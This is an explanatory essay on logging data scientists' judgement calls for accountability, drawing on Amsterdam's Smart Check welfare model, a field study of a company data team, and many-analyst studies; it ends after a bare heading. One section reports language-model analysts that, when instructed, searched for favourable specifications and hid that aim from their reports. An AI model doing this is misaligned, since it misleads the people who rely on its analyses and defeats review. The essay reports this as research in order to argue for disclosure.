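# Documenting data scientists' judgement calls as an accountability practice in organisations

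## What is a discretionary decision in data science, and who has to answer for it?

Data science is the work of collecting, preparing, modelling and analysing data by computer, usually to predict something or to support a decision. A discretionary decision is a choice that no rule settles and on which competent people could reasonably differ. Choosing which data records to delete or which error rate to report to a client is often such a decision. A decision record is a dated entry that states one choice, the alternatives, the reason, the evidence and the people responsible. A project's decision records, kept in order, form its decision log. The log's purpose is accountability, meaning that somebody can later explain and defend the choices to people entitled to ask about them.

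Much ordinary data work involves discretion, because analysts have methods and conventions to go by but must still judge how they apply to the data at hand. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) calls this work "rule-based, as opposed to rule-bound", a phrase taken from earlier research. Legal compliance and mistakes are not discretionary decisions. If the law bars a lender from using race as an input, leaving race out is compliance, and a typing error that doubles someone's salary is a mistake.

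### A project from start to finish

*How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (Zhang, Muller and Wang, 2020), a survey of 183 IBM employees, divides a data science project into six stages, from understanding the problem to communicating with clients. There are seven if acquiring data and cleaning it are counted separately. Teams rarely go through the stages just once in order. In CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted formal model of the process, they move back and forth between steps.

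Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, shows where judgement calls arise. The city developed it from 2019 to 2023. The city gave code, documents and aggregate results to journalists, who published a technical account through the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and a longer story, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

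The team began by framing the question. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those. It turned this goal into a prediction of whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective reading. The quantity a model predicts is its target variable, and choosing one nearly always involves a substitution like this. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank replacing "creditworthiness" with the probability of missing a loan payment. An employer may define a "good" employee by sales figures because, as Passi and Barocas observe, sales are easier to monitor than personability.

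The next step was obtaining data. Amsterdam used 3,400 past investigations, which had the advantage of known outcomes. But the group was unusual, because more than half carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of the beneficiary population. A random sample of applications would have been closer to the real intake, but it would have required investigating many people whom nobody suspected.

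The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team responded with a judgement call in preprocessing (selecting, cleaning, merging and reshaping data before fitting a model). It reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and among the remaining cases it did the reverse. The reweighting corrected for nationality but not for other demographic differences.

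During feature engineering, the team settled on 15 input variables, or features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. Leaving them out is defensible, but there is a respectable case against it. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) point out in *One Model Many Scores* that removing a protected characteristic does not necessarily make a model fairer, because other inputs often correlate with it.

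Model selection requires distinguishing algorithms from models, which people blur in everyday speech. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), a field study of one company's data team, defines an algorithm as a general statistical or computational method and a model as the result of applying one to a particular dataset. Amsterdam used an algorithm called the "explainable boosting machine", whose workings are easier to follow than those of most alternatives. The city produced two models from it, one before reweighting and one after. It also had to set a threshold, and sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 to investigators.

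Evaluation required deciding which mistakes mattered most, and the arithmetic is explained below. At hand-over to a live pilot, one open question was whether caseworkers should keep screening the same applications so that the city could compare their results with the model's. The published accounts disagree on what happened. Lighthouse Reports reports that the model fully replaced the old screening, while according to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed each application alongside it.

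### Which mistakes count

A model that sorts cases into two groups can produce two kinds of correct result and two kinds of error. The table shows all four for Smart Check's first version, per 100 Dutch and per 100 non-Dutch applicants. The counts are calculated from rates that Lighthouse Reports published, and are rounded to whole people.

| | Investigation warranted | Investigation not warranted |
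|---|---|---|
| **Model flagged the application** | True positive: 21 Dutch, 35 non-Dutch | False positive: 14 Dutch, 18 non-Dutch |
| **Model did not flag it** | False negative: 26 Dutch, 24 non-Dutch | True negative: 39 Dutch, 23 non-Dutch |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag (true positives divided by all reported positives). It was 60 percent for Dutch applicants and 67 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of cases deserving a flag that the model flagged (true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives). It was about 44 percent for Dutch applicants and about 59 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Specificity is the share of cases not deserving a flag that the model did not flag (true negatives divided by true negatives plus false positives). Unlike the other two measures, it was higher for Dutch applicants,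 at 74 percent compared with 56 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

A non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order had a 44 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for such a Dutch applicant. Someone who reported only precision could have presented the same model as harder on Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. Reporting only accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, would have hidden the difference almost entirely, since the figures for the two groups were 60 and 58 percent.

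The city chose another measure, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group (14 and 18 in the table). It argued that groundless investigations hurt people and that groups should bear that burden equally. Others could reasonably have chosen specificity or precision. When the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, improving fairness by one measure tends to worsen it by another, so no one can choose the measure by calculation alone.

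### Weighed, habitual and unnoticed choices

Amsterdam settled on a fairness measure through argument, but people make many choices in data work without any. Simson and colleagues sorted the choices in data work by how consciously people make them. They needed a list of these choices for multiverse analysis, which reruns an analysis under every combination of defensible options. People usually compare options when they choose a model and its settings. They make other choices knowingly but out of habit. An analyst may replace incomes with their logarithms because that is common practice, without considering alternatives. People make still other choices without realising that they are choosing. Simson and colleagues give the example of a cutoff that somebody shifts after the model is finished because of an outside constraint, such as a budget that covers help for only a tenth of the population.

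Readers can't tell from a setting alone where it came from. A threshold of 0.56 might come from a careful comparison, a previous project, or the number of investigators available that month.

The journalists found that Smart Check's model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. A city spokesperson replied that the bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children or not". It is unclear from the published accounts whether somebody decided against that check or nobody thought of it, so it is hard to tell whether the omission was a discretionary decision.

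All of these are discretionary decisions, because competent people could have chosen otherwise, whether or not anyone noticed the choice. Some are easier to log than others. A person who has weighed alternatives can write them down, but someone acting out of habit needs a prompt, such as a colleague asking why. An unnoticed choice cannot be logged until someone notices it, and Simson and colleagues count revealing such choices among the benefits of listing decisions systematically.

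### Who answers, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation can be formal, informal or self-imposed. Consequences range from fines to a damaged reputation, and the definition requires only that they be possible. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, which is often little more than good conduct. Bovens proposed it for the study of European public institutions, but it can be applied to companies with little difficulty.

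Amsterdam had a relationship of this kind. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. The model was flagging more people than intended, and the bias had returned in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. He later told the council that he would have found such a result very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This is consistent with Bovens's expectation that actors adjust their conduct to the verdict they foresee.

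The Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had a weaker position. It questioned the plan in three meetings and called for the city to drop it in March 2022. The city removed age and reduced the number of inputs, then went ahead. By Bovens's test, this was closer to consultation than to accountability, because the committee could judge the project but could not impose consequences.

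Bovens does not write about data work, but his elements translate into demands on a written record. Take the reweighting.

- **Actor and forum:** the names and roles of the people who decided on it, and of whoever was entitled to review it.
- **Obligation:** a reference to the contract, policy or law that requires the account. The record can cite this duty but cannot create it.
- **Conduct:** what the team did to the weights and when, precisely enough for someone else to repeat it.
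- **Explanation and justification:** the reason as it stood at the time, with the options the team turned down, such as correcting for gender too.
- **Questioning:** the bias figures before and after. A forum that sees only the conclusion has little to ask about.
- **Judgement:** the standard the team had set itself, for instance how large a gap between groups it would tolerate.
- **Consequences:** who had the authority to approve or halt the step, and what followed.

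*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment of the same relationship, describes account-giving as something that happens essentially after the event. By then much of this information may be gone, which makes the written record matter more. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, warn that nobody can deduce a system's development history from its finished components alone, and that reconstructing it later may be very hard. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its own split between training and test data.

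People also move on. The manager of the Smart Check pilot joined after the reweighting, and one of its data scientists has since left the city. Bovens calls the general difficulty of identifying who is responsible the problem of many hands. He writes that conduct in a large organisation often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Data projects are prone to this problem. Zhang and colleagues asked about five roles (engineer, researcher, domain expert, manager and communicator) and found that respondents often held several at once.

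Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign accountability: to the organisation as a whole, to the person at the top, to any member on behalf of all, or to each individual for their own contribution. He considers the individual approach the most morally adequate because it matches blame to what each person did. It also depends most on records. Groot Wassink could answer for Smart Check because of his office, but judging whoever chose the weights fairly would require knowing who that was and what they knew at the time.

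### Documentation, transparency and explanation

Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation, which is what an organisation writes down, from transparency, which is what it shows to others. They do so because complete internal records may never reach an interested outsider, and published material may omit relevant details from those records.

Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, illustrates the gap. It gives the model's purpose, its data sources and the number of data points it used (15). It mentions a bias analysis but omits the reweighting and the fairness measure the city chose. The version last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot led the city to abandon the model, marks it as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.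 Publication is also not accountability in Bovens's sense, because no particular forum has to examine what an organisation publishes.

Explaining a single output is a separate task. Passi and Jackson distinguish an account of how a model works in principle from an account of why it produced a given result. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a related distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*. Process-based explanations cover how an organisation governed a system's design and use, and outcome-based explanations cover what happened in a particular decision. The ICO has been reviewing the parent guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it produced with The Alan Turing Institute, since a change in the law in June 2025.

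Decision records explain how a model was built. With an explainable boosting machine, a caseworker could in principle see how much assets or number of addresses had raised an applicant's score, but the people who chose the features would have to explain why they counted addresses.

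## Why does documenting the code leave these judgement calls invisible?

Code documentation means the comments, notebook text, readme files and manuals that explain what code does and how to run it. A team can keep all of these in good order without writing down why it chose one option over another. Passi and Jackson saw roughly this in their field study of a company's data team.

The company, called DeepNetwork in the paper, is a multi-billion-dollar US e-commerce and media business that owns more than 100 smaller companies. Its data science team of eight to eleven people built models for those companies. Passi worked on the team as a data scientist from June to November 2017 and led two of its projects, although the paper describes two others. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, business analysts and executives, and over 400 pages of notes.

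DeepNetwork strongly emphasised documenting code. The everyday discretionary work of preprocessing data, selecting models and engineering features was less visible and less documented. Passi and Jackson recommend that companies also document "data decisions, model choices, and interim results". An interim result is the outcome of any trial or comparison during development, including those the team later abandons.

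The finding takes up only a few sentences near the end of the paper. Passi and Jackson do not count documents or describe their contents, so the finding rests on what one person observed while doing the work for six months at a single company. They also started detailed project and decision documentation at DeepNetwork, but they report no measured effect, and it is unclear whether the team kept it up.

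*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a later review, reports that Passi and Jackson found that poor documentation of features and performance measures led to ambiguous evaluations and made model outputs hard to explain. Passi and Jackson do describe both problems, but they don't blame them on missing documentation. They attribute the ambiguous evaluations mainly to colleagues who valued different measures, and the hard-to-explain outputs to a neural network that even its builder struggled to explain.

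### The car-loan project

One of DeepNetwork's companies, AutoServe, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had bad credit or little credit history. It sold these "leads" to dealers and lenders and wanted to predict which leads would get a loan. The first plan was to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. It failed because few dealers told the company whom they had approved. This explanation comes from Passi and Barocas, who evidently describe the same project under other pseudonyms, since the dates and quotations match.

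The team turned to credit scores instead. It had them for only about 100,000 of roughly 1,000,000 leads, and only as ranges, which differed between suppliers. A person with a score of 490 might be in one supplier's 476 to 525 range and another's 451 to 500 range. A data scientist called Max (also a pseudonym) began to reconcile the ranges.

Business analysts then offered a shortcut. Market analysis and some word of mouth in the business suggested that people with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan, so Max only had to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500 instead of reconciling every range.

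The range from 476 to 525 was still a problem because it contained many leads and the cut-off fell in the middle of it. Max tried several ways to handle these leads, but each one made the model less accurate. He eventually deleted every lead in that range, and the model reached a reported accuracy of 76 percent. He admitted the solution was imperfect but thought it was a good way forward.

A footnote in Passi and Jackson's paper defines the 76 percent as the share of leads identified by the model as above 500 that really were, which is precision rather than accuracy in the usual sense. The main text nevertheless treats the model as right about all but a quarter of the leads and compares this with a 50/50 guess, a comparison that works for accuracy but not for precision. If, say, 70 percent of the remaining leads had scores above 500, a model that flagged every lead would have had a precision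 of 70 percent. The paper does not report the real share, or how many people above 500 the model missed.

AutoServe's project manager recalled getting a PowerPoint with some numbers and a short note on the technique, and feeling that the only question was "do you like these numbers?" The staff didn't, and they declined even a pilot test. In Passi and Barocas's account, the best accuracy Max achieved was slightly better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project two months later. Passi and Barocas mention neither the deletion nor the 76 percent. Both accuracy figures could be right if the lower one includes the awkward range and the higher one excludes it, but neither paper confirms this.

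### The deletion as a line of code

DeepNetwork's code is confidential. In Python, a common programming language, the deletion might look like this:

```python
# Remove leads in the 476-525 credit score range
leads = leads[leads["score_range"] != "476-525"]
```

As code documentation, this is perfectly adequate. The comment is accurate, and another programmer could run the line or change it. Someone who wanted to judge the choice would still be missing most of what matters:

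- Max had tried other ways of handling these leads and dropped them because the results got worse. The line contains no trace of them.
- The reason for the deletion was the cut-off of 500, which came from the business analysts and rested partly on word of mouth. The number 500 does not appear.
- A reader cannot tell who objected, or whether anyone had the chance to. Passi and Jackson mention no objection to the deletion itself.
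- The model now serves people with scores near 500 badly. Passi and Barocas point out that mistakes there are especially costly in this business, which needs to find people just above the threshold.

A reader could also easily miss that the line removes a person with a score of 490 only if the supplier used the range 476 to 525. An identical person whose supplier used the range 451 to 500 stays in the data.

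A better comment, such as "this range straddles the 500 cut-off", would take a few seconds to write and give the next programmer the immediate reason. But AutoServe's analysts, who came up with the cut-off, had little need to open the file, and the comment would disappear from the current version as soon as somebody removed the line.

The difficulty extends beyond deletions. Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Code availability is not enough*, give the example of a line that keeps only the rows in which a variable x is greater than zero. An analyst might write this line to study only the people for whom a positive value is meaningful, or write the identical line to remove invalid entries because the dataset uses zero and negative numbers as codes for missing values. The first decision changes whom the analysis is about, while the second is data cleaning, so a reviewer would want to ask different questions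 about each.

### What the deletion does to the reported figure

Max could delete the awkward leads near 500 because he knew their score ranges. Nobody knew which of the roughly 900,000 unscored leads were near 500, so the model would have had to classify those too. A precision figure calculated without such leads is therefore likely to be too high.

A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that the model is put to work on new leads, and that 80 percent of those it flags as above 500 lie outside the deleted range. For these, its precision is the reported 76 percent. The other 20 percent lie inside the range, where it does no better than a coin flip, at 50 percent. The overall precision is then

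0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.608 + 0.100 = 0.708,

or 70.8 percent. Out of every 1,000 flagged leads, 292 would be wrong instead of 240. If half of the flagged leads lay inside the range, precision would fall to 63 percent.

Only the 76 percent in this calculation comes from the study. AutoServe could not have measured precision inside the range from the data it had, because a lead marked "476 to 525" might be on either side of 500. According to Passi and Barocas, US law also prevented it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. At most, the team could have reported a precision of 76 percent outside the range and an unknown precision inside it. A reader of the results could have added that caveat only if they knew about the deletion.

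### Choices that leave no code behind

Earlier in the same project, Max noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He could not see why they would need this kind of loan, so he suspected errors in the data and wanted to fix them first. The director of data science told him, "Don't fix anything, please!" DeepNetwork's chief technology officer added that such people might have built up debts or filed for bankruptcy. The decision to leave the records unchanged was arguably more important than many that end up in code, but it produced no code to comment on.

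Software applies a default setting when an analyst doesn't specify one, so an analysis can also depend on choices the analyst did not make. Zhang and Peng used a language model to rebuild 25 analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, working from the original analysts' written reports. Six of the rebuilt results differed noticeably from the published ones, and Zhang and Peng traced one of these differences to software settings. The original program, SPSS, had averaged the effect across football leagues, whereas their own program, R, by default gives the effect for a single reference league. The statistical model was the same, but the original analysts had not reported the setting.

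Passi and Jackson's other case is about churn, the business term for customers cancelling a service. DeltaTribe, another DeepNetwork company, managed customer relations for clients such as dentists and vets, and wanted to know which clients were about to leave. Max and a colleague, David, each built a model. David used monthly subscription data going back two years. Max used daily data on what clients did on the platform, which the company overwrote each day. Max's model had an "accuracy", which again meant precision, of about 30 percent, and David's about 20 percent. Unless Max saved his own copy of the data, nobody could later rerun his code and get the same result, however well he had documented it.

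The two sides also disagreed about which error to minimise. DeltaTribe's chief technology officer wanted to prioritise sensitivity and leave precision for later. His staff contacted about 2,700 clients a month, and he would be happy if those included all 500 who were likely to leave. The data scientists instead tuned their models for specificity, so that DeltaTribe would not waste effort on clients who were going to stay. A programmer reading the finished code could work out what the models optimised, but not that the client company's chief technology officer had asked for something else.

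How to present the results was also a judgement call. The team first labelled each client as likely or unlikely to leave, then switched to a list ranked by probability. The director of data science thought this would make a weak model more useful to the business. He also said, "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%". In the code, the switch would probably look like a small, unremarkable change to the output.

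### What data teams write down

DeepNetwork was one company, and the best available numbers come from IBM, where Zhang and colleagues surveyed employees through the company's Slack channels on data science from January to April 2019. Of the 183 respondents, 76 named at least one tool they used, and the researchers sorted these 76 into three clusters by their answers. The table gives the percentage of each cluster that reported each way of documenting code or data.

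| | Mainly Python and SPSS (44 people) | Mainly GitHub and Slack (19 people) | Mainly Jupyter notebooks (13 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code:** in-line comments | 90.5 | 100 | 84.6 |
| **Code:** longer blocks of comments | 38.1 | 68.4 | 30.8 |
| **Code:** text cells in notebooks | 38.1 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| **Code:** separate documents | 28.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| **Data:** labels on columns | 75 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
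| **Data:** data dictionary | 40 | 50 | 63.6 |
| **Data:** separate documents | 50 | 77.8 | 45.5 |

Nearly everyone commented their code, but between a quarter and a third of each cluster did not label the columns of their data. This may be partly because more people expected others to reuse their code (79 percent) than their data (60 percent). The clusters are small, however, and among the notebook users one person's answer changes a figure by about eight percentage points.

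The survey covered how people documented code and data, but did not treat decisions as a separate category. Its most relevant question was about which tools people used at each stage of a project. For feature engineering, respondents named few tools for writing documents and almost none for live discussion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the teams apparently did not record their decisions explicitly at this stage. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because someone might well explain a feature in a code comment or a GitHub discussion. The researchers found a similar gap in work on detecting and reducing bias, except perhaps for some shared files.

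More recent studies suggest that the gap persists, but none repeats the IBM survey, so it is hard to say whether practice has improved since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* lists inconsistent standards between teams and unclear responsibility for documentation among the continuing problems. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of public datasets and found that the sections on intended uses were the most complete. The least complete sections covered data collection and processing, the stages at which somebody decides what to leave out.

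Participants in an interview study, *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), said that people forget assumptions over time if nobody states them when they first come up. Many also hinted that documentation for internal projects gets little serious thought.

*Dirty Data in the Newsroom* (2025), a comparison of data journalists and data scientists, found that five of its 36 participants kept a separate record called a "data diary", usually in a word processor. A diary might include the steps taken, the data's limitations and a phone number for questions about the data. The journalists used diaries partly because they prepared data in many tools, so no single script contained all the steps.

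### How notebooks lose abandoned work

Data scientists do much of their work in computational notebooks, of which Jupyter is the best known. A notebook combines code, results and text in a series of cells, which the user can edit and run in any order. Its designers wanted analysts to explain their work as they went along, so a notebook is a good place to check whether analysts record their reasons alongside their code.

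For *Exploration and Explanation in Computational Notebooks* (2018), Rule, Tabard and Hollan downloaded 1.23 million public notebooks from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and found that 27.6 percent contained no text. They then read 145 notebooks that accompanied academic publications. Of those with code comments, 99 percent used them to describe what the code did and only 10 percent to explain the analyst's reasoning. Half contained alternative code that the analyst had turned into comments so that the computer would skip it. Readers can see that the analyst tried something else, but they usually won't learn why the analyst rejected it.

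Newer notebooks look much the same. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, collected the code behind papers published in *Nature* in 2024 and read 19 notebooks closely. They classified 54.9 percent of the code comments as descriptions of what the code did and only 5.4 percent (22 of roughly 400) as reasons. Only slightly more of the text cells, 6.9 percent, contained reasons. Company notebooks may differ from these published scientific ones, but people are unlikely to explain themselves more fully in files they never expect to publish.

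Published notebooks are also the tidy ones. Rule and colleagues interviewed 15 academic analysts, who called their working notebooks messy and said they had to clean them before sharing. One described a trade-off between documenting every step and keeping only the latest state of the question. Another had wanted Jupyter to be "the tool that tracked what I did" and was sad that it wasn't. When someone edits a cell and runs it again, the new version replaces the old one. According to *Tidynote* (2026), turning an exploratory notebook into a clear one takes effort and often can't be undone.

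Cleaning up a notebook is good code documentation practice because a shorter notebook is easier to read and run. But it tends to remove the failed attempts that would help someone judge the final choice. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) cites earlier research which found that data scientists' attempts to preserve the history of an analysis can reduce readability. Researchers who study data science face a similar problem. *Data Makes Better Data Scientists* (2024) notes that quantitative studies have mostly examined final pipelines, which reveal little about how people arrived at them.

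### Doesn't version control already keep everything?

Programmers may reply that version control software such as Git already solves this problem. Git stores a snapshot of a project's files each time somebody "commits" a change, along with the date, the person's name and a short message. Deleted lines remain in the history. If Max had committed each attempt, a colleague could have recovered them all, and his messages could have explained why he gave up on each one. Teams whose members review one another's changes also leave a written discussion.

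A disciplined team could keep its decision log in the version control system, but the history contains only what people commit, and they often don't commit exploratory work. Analysts commonly copy variables, pieces of code or whole notebooks to keep versions informally instead of using the standard tools, according to research cited in *Evaluating Navigation and Comparison Performance of Computational Notebooks* (2024). In *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), one participant saved results outside the notebook and pasted them back in for comparison, and two others started a new notebook when the old one got messy. A week later, even the analyst might struggle to tell which copy produced a particular number.

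Keeping the code also does not guarantee that anyone has kept the data files it needs. Kashiwa and colleagues tried to run the 19 notebooks in their study, all from public code repositories, and could fully reproduce the results of only two. Eleven failed because data files were missing.

Better tools can close some of these gaps. Fang and Sundaram (2025) observe in *Enhancing Computational Notebooks with Code+Data Space Versioning* that people explore data by undoing steps and branching off, whereas notebook software is designed for working in sequence. Their prototype, Kishuboard, keeps versions of both the code and the data in a notebook session, so users can return to an earlier state of either. In their tests, it made people significantly more productive at data science tasks. A tool like this might have preserved Max's abandoned attempts without any effort on his part.

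Somebody would still have to write the reasons down. Language models can help to reconstruct decisions from finished work, but as Zhang and Peng put it, "no model can recover an intent the text does not express". The name attached to a change can also mislead, because it only identifies who committed the code. At AutoServe that would presumably have been Max, although the business analysts had supplied the cut-off that made the deletion attractive. Someone replaying his work step by step would see the results get worse with each attempt and then the leads disappear. They could probably guess why he deleted them, but they could not know that the number 500 rested partly on word of mouth, or that two senior colleagues had stopped him from altering the records of 50,000 other people.

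## How much can an unrecorded choice change the result?

A single project seldom shows how far its judgement calls moved the result, because the team reports only one version of the analysis. Researchers have measured the effect in two ways. In a many-analyst study, independent analysts answer the same question with the same data, and the organisers compare the answers. In a multiverse analysis, researchers rerun one analysis with different choices.

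### Twenty-nine answers about red cards

The analyses of red cards and skin colour that Zhang and Peng rebuilt come from *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, an influential early many-analyst study. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams records of 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain. The records covered every referee those players had met in their careers. Each team chose its own method, got comments from other teams who could not yet see its results, and could then revise its analysis before the final report.

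The organisers compared the teams' answers as odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a value of 1 means no difference. The median of the teams' estimates was 1.31. If referees sent off very light-skinned players in 4 of every 1,000 matches (odds of 4 to 996), that ratio would mean they sent off very dark-skinned players in about 5.2 of every 1,000.

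The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, which in the same example means 3.6 to 11.6 sendings-off. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The full range of estimates makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The middle half ran only from 1.21 to 1.39, and the team that estimated 2.93 gave a margin of uncertainty from 0.11 to 78.66, so it had learned almost nothing about the size of the effect. But teams that agreed on the size could still disagree about whether the effect was statistically significant, as did two teams that both estimated 1.28.

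Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other variables, such as a player's position or height. Ten teams' decision to adjust for a player's league or club caused an argument. The data gave the league and club only at the time of collection, but the red cards went back over whole careers. One team leader suspected that adjusting for these variables explained some of the non-significant results. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without the two variables, then let each team decide which version to keep.

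The more expert teams' estimates were just as spread out as those of the less expert teams, so hiring better analysts would not have solved the problem. The more expert teams did find a significant effect somewhat more often (78 percent against 68 percent). Analyses that other teams rated highly gave much the same results as those they rated poorly, and the team leaders' initial beliefs were not significantly related to their teams' results.

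### Can a list of choices explain the differences?

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to trace differences in teams' results to their causes. They gave 73 teams international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the 1,253 models the teams submitted, more than half showed no clear effect, about a quarter showed a negative one and 16.9 percent a positive one. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

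The organisers examined the models and identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, a count that also includes team characteristics such as expertise. These factors left about 95 percent of the variance in the results unexplained, and the design choices accounted for only 2.6 percent.

Because the teams started from the same data, nearly all the variation must have come from something they did, so the 95 percent is not evidence that their choices had little effect. Some of the variation came from choices that only one or two teams made, which the organisers had to leave out, and some probably came from combinations of choices too numerous to test with 71 teams' results. Some was error, since a few teams' results changed after the organisers found mistakes in their code. The 95 percent suggests that a reader could not have predicted the result from a form with 107 boxes ticked,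 and that somebody would have had to rerun the analysis.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The teams could choose among six measures of policy support, from jobs to pensions, and at least two measures of immigration. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that careful specification matters, but said they had wanted to imitate a common situation in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

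The red-card question was similarly ambiguous. It could mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, and only the second reading calls for adjusting for a player's position. Engzell's objection is a good reason not to despair of social science, but it is less reassuring about data science in organisations, where someone has to turn a phrase like "investigation worthy" into a number before modelling can begin.

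In a broader sample of studies, reanalysis usually changed the numerical result but not the conclusion. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalysed each of 100 claims, one per published study. In 34 percent of the reanalyses, the result matched the original within a narrow tolerance, while 74 percent reached the same conclusion as the original. Another 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect.

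### The weight of data cleaning

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Portner and Gallegos (2025) tested which kind of choice matters most by having 146 teams estimate the effect of a policy three times. The teams worked first with few constraints, then with a prescribed research design, and finally with that design plus data the organisers had already cleaned.

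The middle half of the estimates initially covered a range of 3.1 percentage points. The range grew to 4.0 points when the design was prescribed, largely because teams did not follow the instructions exactly. With pre-cleaned data, it fell to 2.4 points. The teams also differed in how many people they included in the analysis, and the middle half of the first-round sample sizes covered a range of almost 300,000. Prescribing the design cut this range to about 29,000, and supplying clean data reduced it to zero.

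Readers of a finished study are least likely to hear about the choices made in cleaning the data. In an earlier project, Huntington-Klein and co-authors (2021) assigned seven researchers to repeat each of two published analyses. No two researchers had the same sample size, and many of their decisions about preparing the data would probably not have appeared in a publication. Similarly, the review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the scans in the same way.

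### AI analysts and the instructions they receive

The red-card project took about 20 months. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the human teams with language models that write and run their own code. Each AI analyst received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and carried out the whole analysis alone. The three datasets were the red-card data, data from an experiment on whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and American election surveys, which the analysts used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

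Another language model audited all 4,946 runs and rejected those with problems such as invented results or the wrong quantity. Results still varied widely across the 3,303 runs that passed. In the election data, some runs found a positive effect and others a negative one.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some analysts received neutral wording, and others read that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. The rest had to search for specifications that supported it and, under the most extreme instructions, leave this aim out of the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme instructions than under the sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming data. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

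The 66-point gap therefore reflects a deliberate search for a favourable answer, which goes well beyond ordinary discretion. The auditor rejected 57 percent of runs under the most extreme instructions, compared with 23 percent under neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it, so some of the searching produced work that looked sound. Similarly, a manager might keep asking an AI assistant for a better number, and the final code and report could pass a review while the requests stayed in a chat window. Bertran and colleagues want analysts to disclose their exact prompts along with the code and data.

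### How a multiverse analysis works

A multiverse analysis needs only one team and a computer. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the choices in the analysis and the defensible options for each.
2. Form a grid of every possible combination. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of options, so three choices with 2, 3 and 4 options give 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.
3. Rerun the whole analysis for each combination and save the result.
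4. Work out how much of the variation in the results goes with each choice.

Finally, the team averages the results under each option of a choice and divides the variance of these averages by the variance of all the results. This gives the share of the variance that the choice explains on its own. But some effects appear only when choices combine. The invented results below show the difference in error rates between two groups of applicants under four versions of a model.

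| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep incomplete records** | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Delete incomplete records** | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The average difference is 0.15 in both rows and both columns, so all the variation comes from the combination of the two choices. An analyst who started at the top left and changed each setting separately would conclude that both changes made the model less fair, and would never discover that making them together leaves the difference at 0.05.

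### 61,440 versions of one model

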